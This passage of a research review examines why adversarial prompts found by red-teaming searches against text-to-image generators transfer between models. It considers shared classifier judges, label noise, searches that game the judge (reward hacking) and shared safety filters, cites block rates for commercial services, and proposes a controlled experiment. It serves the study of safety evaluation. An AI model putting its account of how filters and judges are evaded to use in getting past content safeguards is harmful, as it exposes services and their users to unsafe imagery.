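FLIRT, GenBreak and AdvPIE all guide the search with a classifier and then use the same one, at least in part, to count successes. Suppose that this classifier misclassifies pictures of a tomato-throwing festival as bloodshed 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a prompt for real bloodshed produces it in 70 per cent of images and the classifier flags 90 per cent of those, giving a success rate of about 63 per cent. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will select the festival prompt.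 Any competent generator can draw a festival, so the measured transfer rate will be about 95 per cent if the same classifier judges the images and zero if careful people do.

The usual judges make enough mistakes for this to matter. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 photographs and generated images by hand and ran eight classifiers on them. They also tested the rule that Mehrabi and colleagues used, which counts an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. The rule had an F1 score of 0.665 on the categories the two classifiers cover. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images that are flagged, and a judge with two-thirds on both would score about the same. The test images were hard, since the researchers had collected them with unsafe search terms, and the human labellers agreed only moderately. *Robust and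 Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, from May 2026, still uses the pair, with a NudeNet threshold of 0.6 where Chin and colleagues used 0.45.

The errors also followed a pattern. Classifiers often missed nudity and violence in artistic styles, and unsafe images arranged in a grid. As Qu and colleagues applied a stronger oil-painting style to correctly flagged photographs, three classifiers generally recognised fewer of them. A target model that tends to produce painterly images could therefore seem safer than it is, and transfer to it would seem rarer.

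#### What the label-noise test rules out

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping some of the verdicts at random. Without flips, 93.2 per cent of the prompts from FLIRT's scoring version succeeded. The rate was 89.0 per cent when they flipped 5 per cent of the verdicts, 87.9 per cent when they flipped 10 per cent, and 77.6 per cent when they flipped 20 per cent.

Most of that decline may be simple arithmetic. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts is flipped in the final count and the search itself is unaffected, a true rate $\alpha$ becomes

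$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha + \varepsilon\,(1-\alpha)$$

which gives 88.9, 84.6 and 75.9 per cent. The older method by Perez and colleagues even improved as the noise increased, from 36.7 to 40.5 per cent. That would be odd if the noise only disturbed the search, but it is what the formula predicts for any rate below 50 per cent, because the flips turn more failures into successes than the reverse.

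The flips may also not have affected the most important part of the search. The scoring version compares the classifiers' probabilities, while the test flipped their yes-or-no verdicts. If the probabilities did not change, a harmless picture with a flipped verdict still had a low score, so its prompt would rarely have replaced one of the examples.

A search can't learn to exploit random flips. With 20 per cent of verdicts flipped at random, a harmless prompt passes one time in five, and twice in a row only 4 per cent of the time. But the festival prompt passes almost every time, so the search learns to write more like it. A better test would have people check a sample of the successes from early and late in the search. If the share of false alarms grew, the search would be exploiting the judge.

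#### Checks by people and by other judges

In Chin and colleagues' human check of the flagged images, 2 to 8 per cent of the flags for P4D-N's nudity prompts were wrong, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 39 per cent for random strings. The same judge flagged both sets, so its error rate on one set of prompts is a poor guide to its error rate on another. In a test with a harmless concept, French horns, the classifier was almost perfect on a standard set of photographs, yet 96 per cent of the images it flagged from random strings contained no French horn.

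P4D's lower error rates make sense because it searches for prompts that reproduce the denoiser's predictions for a real unsafe picture, not for prompts that raise the judge's score. Chin and colleagues also say that people checked the flagged images behind all their reported results, which would include the transfer tests. A shared judge therefore can't explain much of P4D's transfer.

A less direct check is possible for AdvPIE. If its search had exploited errors peculiar to Gemma, its success rate should fall more than other methods' when successes are counted with LlavaGuard instead. It fell less than the rate for ART, an older search that Ma and colleagues ran with ART's own models. On the four open models, AdvPIE kept between 73 and 85 per cent of its successes and ART kept between 69 and 76 per cent. This is some evidence that AdvPIE did not rely on errors peculiar to Gemma, but it does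 not rule out errors that Gemma and LlavaGuard share.

Wang and colleagues averaged up to three classifiers in GenBreak's reward to prevent reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what it is supposed to measure. Averaging helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, including Q16 and Stable Diffusion's own filter, start from CLIP's image network, and so does MultiHeaded, one of GenBreak's three. Replacing Q16 with MultiHeaded may therefore change less than it seems. Very different models can also miss the same things. Q16 and GPT-4V, a large OpenAI model that can assess images, both passed 58 images that the human labellers considered hateful.

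### The same filter on both models

A text filter checks only the prompt, so a prompt that passes the filter with one generator will pass the same filter with any other, whatever that generator's encoder or training data. An image filter is less predictable because each generator produces a different image from the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues put the same filters on all their open models, and so did Ma and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also kept the same filters when they moved prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, where more than half of the prompts succeeded.

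Sharing a text filter can greatly increase the transfer rate. In one of AdvPIE's tests, 54.8 per cent of the prompts passed the text filter, and 37.7 per cent both passed and produced an image that Gemma flagged. Suppose that 70 per cent of these successful prompts would produce an unsafe image on another generator. If that generator is behind the same text filter, the transfer rate is 70 per cent. If it is behind an unrelated filter that also accepts 54.8 per cent of prompts, the rate is 38 per cent.

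An image filter can also increase the share of counted successes that are false alarms. Suppose half of 1,000 images are unsafe, and the judge flags 90 per cent of the unsafe ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Without a filter, the judge counts 500 successes, of which 50 are false. Suppose a filter then blocks 80 per cent of the unsafe images and 5 per cent of the safe ones. If the filter and the judge err independently, about 90 real successes and 48 false ones remain. The false share rises from 10 to 35 per cent because the filter removes mostly images that the judge flags correctly.

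A shared filter can't explain the transfer results for FLIRT, because Mehrabi and colleagues normally left Stable Diffusion's filter off. When they turned it on for a separate round of searches, the success rate fell from 93.2 to 86.3 per cent on plain Stable Diffusion and from 86.8 to 55.0 per cent on SLD-strong. A transfer test with the filter on would have mixed the effects of the filter and SLD's guidance.

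For commercial services the explanation is more plausible. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues attribute GenBreak's transfer partly to training on an open generator with content filters, a set-up that resembles real services. But the services' filters evidently differ. Leonardo.Ai blocked 98 of CRT's 100 nudity prompts and only 20 of GenBreak's, while fal.ai blocked 45 of CRT's and 58 of GenBreak's. If both services used the same moderation tool at different strictness settings, the same method's prompts would be blocked more often on both, unless image filters reacted to differences between the generators' pictures.

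GenBreak's hate prompts also worked on fal.ai when nothing was blocked, so a shared filter is not needed to explain at least that result. Wang and colleagues left violence and hate out of their Stability AI test because the service did not check for them. Testing them could have given two more such results, since without a filter they would have shown what the generator itself drew.

A shared filter can explain why a service lets a prompt through, but not why the picture is unsafe. That needs a second cause, and it would be enough for the prompt to plainly describe the unsafe content.

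### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiment needs generators that differ in one part at a time. Training the same design of denoiser with each combination of two text encoders (A and B) and two collections of captioned images (1 and 2) gives four generators: A1, A2, B1 and B2. The encoders should be trained on separate data, and the collections should share no pictures or captions. A second copy of A1, trained from different random weights, would show how much transfer is lost through retraining alone. Friedrich and colleagues have already trained one generator with several encoders and image sets, so the work is feasible, although their main sets differed mostly in how many unsafe images they contained.

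Researchers would search A1 twice, once without a filter and once with one. They would remove near-copies from the successful prompts and run each remaining prompt on all five generators, with ten new seeds per generator. The images from A1 would give the repeat rate. With 400 distinct prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error on each rate would be at most about 5 percentage points, and testing would take 20,000 images per search. Researchers could later apply other filters and judges to the stored prompts and images without generating more.

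Two sets of control prompts would go through the same process. One is overt requests for the same content, written by people who have not seen the search's results. The other is paraphrases that keep the meaning of each found prompt but change its words. When a found prompt is an unreadable token string that nobody can paraphrase, a plain caption of the picture it produced on A1 can be used instead.

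The second judge should share no network with the judge used in the search. People should also rate a random sample of images from every generator without knowing which generator made each one. The sample must include images that no classifier flagged, because checking only flagged images, as Chin and colleagues did, can't show how many unsafe images the judge missed.

The table shows what should happen to the transfer rate after each change if a single cause were responsible for all transfer.

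| Cause of transfer | New encoder | New training data for the denoiser | Paraphrased prompts | Independent judge | Different filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in a shared encoder | Falls | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Word associations from shared data | Holds | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Plain description | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| False alarms of a shared judge | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls | Holds |
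| A shared filter | Holds | Holds | May fall | Holds | Falls |

Real results would probably be mixed, with partial falls in several columns. The plain-description row is hard to confirm because it predicts no fall anywhere, and a study too small to detect a fall would seem to support it. The overt requests provide a firmer test because, if plain description is right, they should work about as well as the found prompts on every unfiltered generator. If the found prompts do much better, their success depends on more than the content they request.

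Existing studies fill few of these cells. In the encoder column, Shahgir and colleagues' token strings did not transfer between encoders and many of P4D's did, but the denoiser also changed in both cases. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed only the encoder, but they then ran a new search, so they did not measure transfer. For the training-data column, Friedrich and colleagues have suitable images but have not published transfer rates.

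The evidence on judges is stronger because it includes the human checks for P4D. A new judge, Grok 4 Fast, also rated the images from 84 of 100 GenBreak hate prompts on Seedream 4.5 as harmful. The target model changed along with the judge, so that test can't show how many of the original successes were false alarms, but prompts that had only fooled the first judge would be unlikely to reach such a high rate. The fal.ai hate result shows that prompts can transfer when there is no filter, but nobody has changed the filter on a fixed generator and counted the successes again.

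The paraphrase column is almost empty. The closest result comes from Zhuang and colleagues' bicycle prompt, where adding text with the suspected meaning did not reproduce the effect of the characters the search had found. They tested this on one harmless prompt and one generator. Filling the column properly would require only a few hundred existing prompts, their paraphrases, and downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, with no new training or search.
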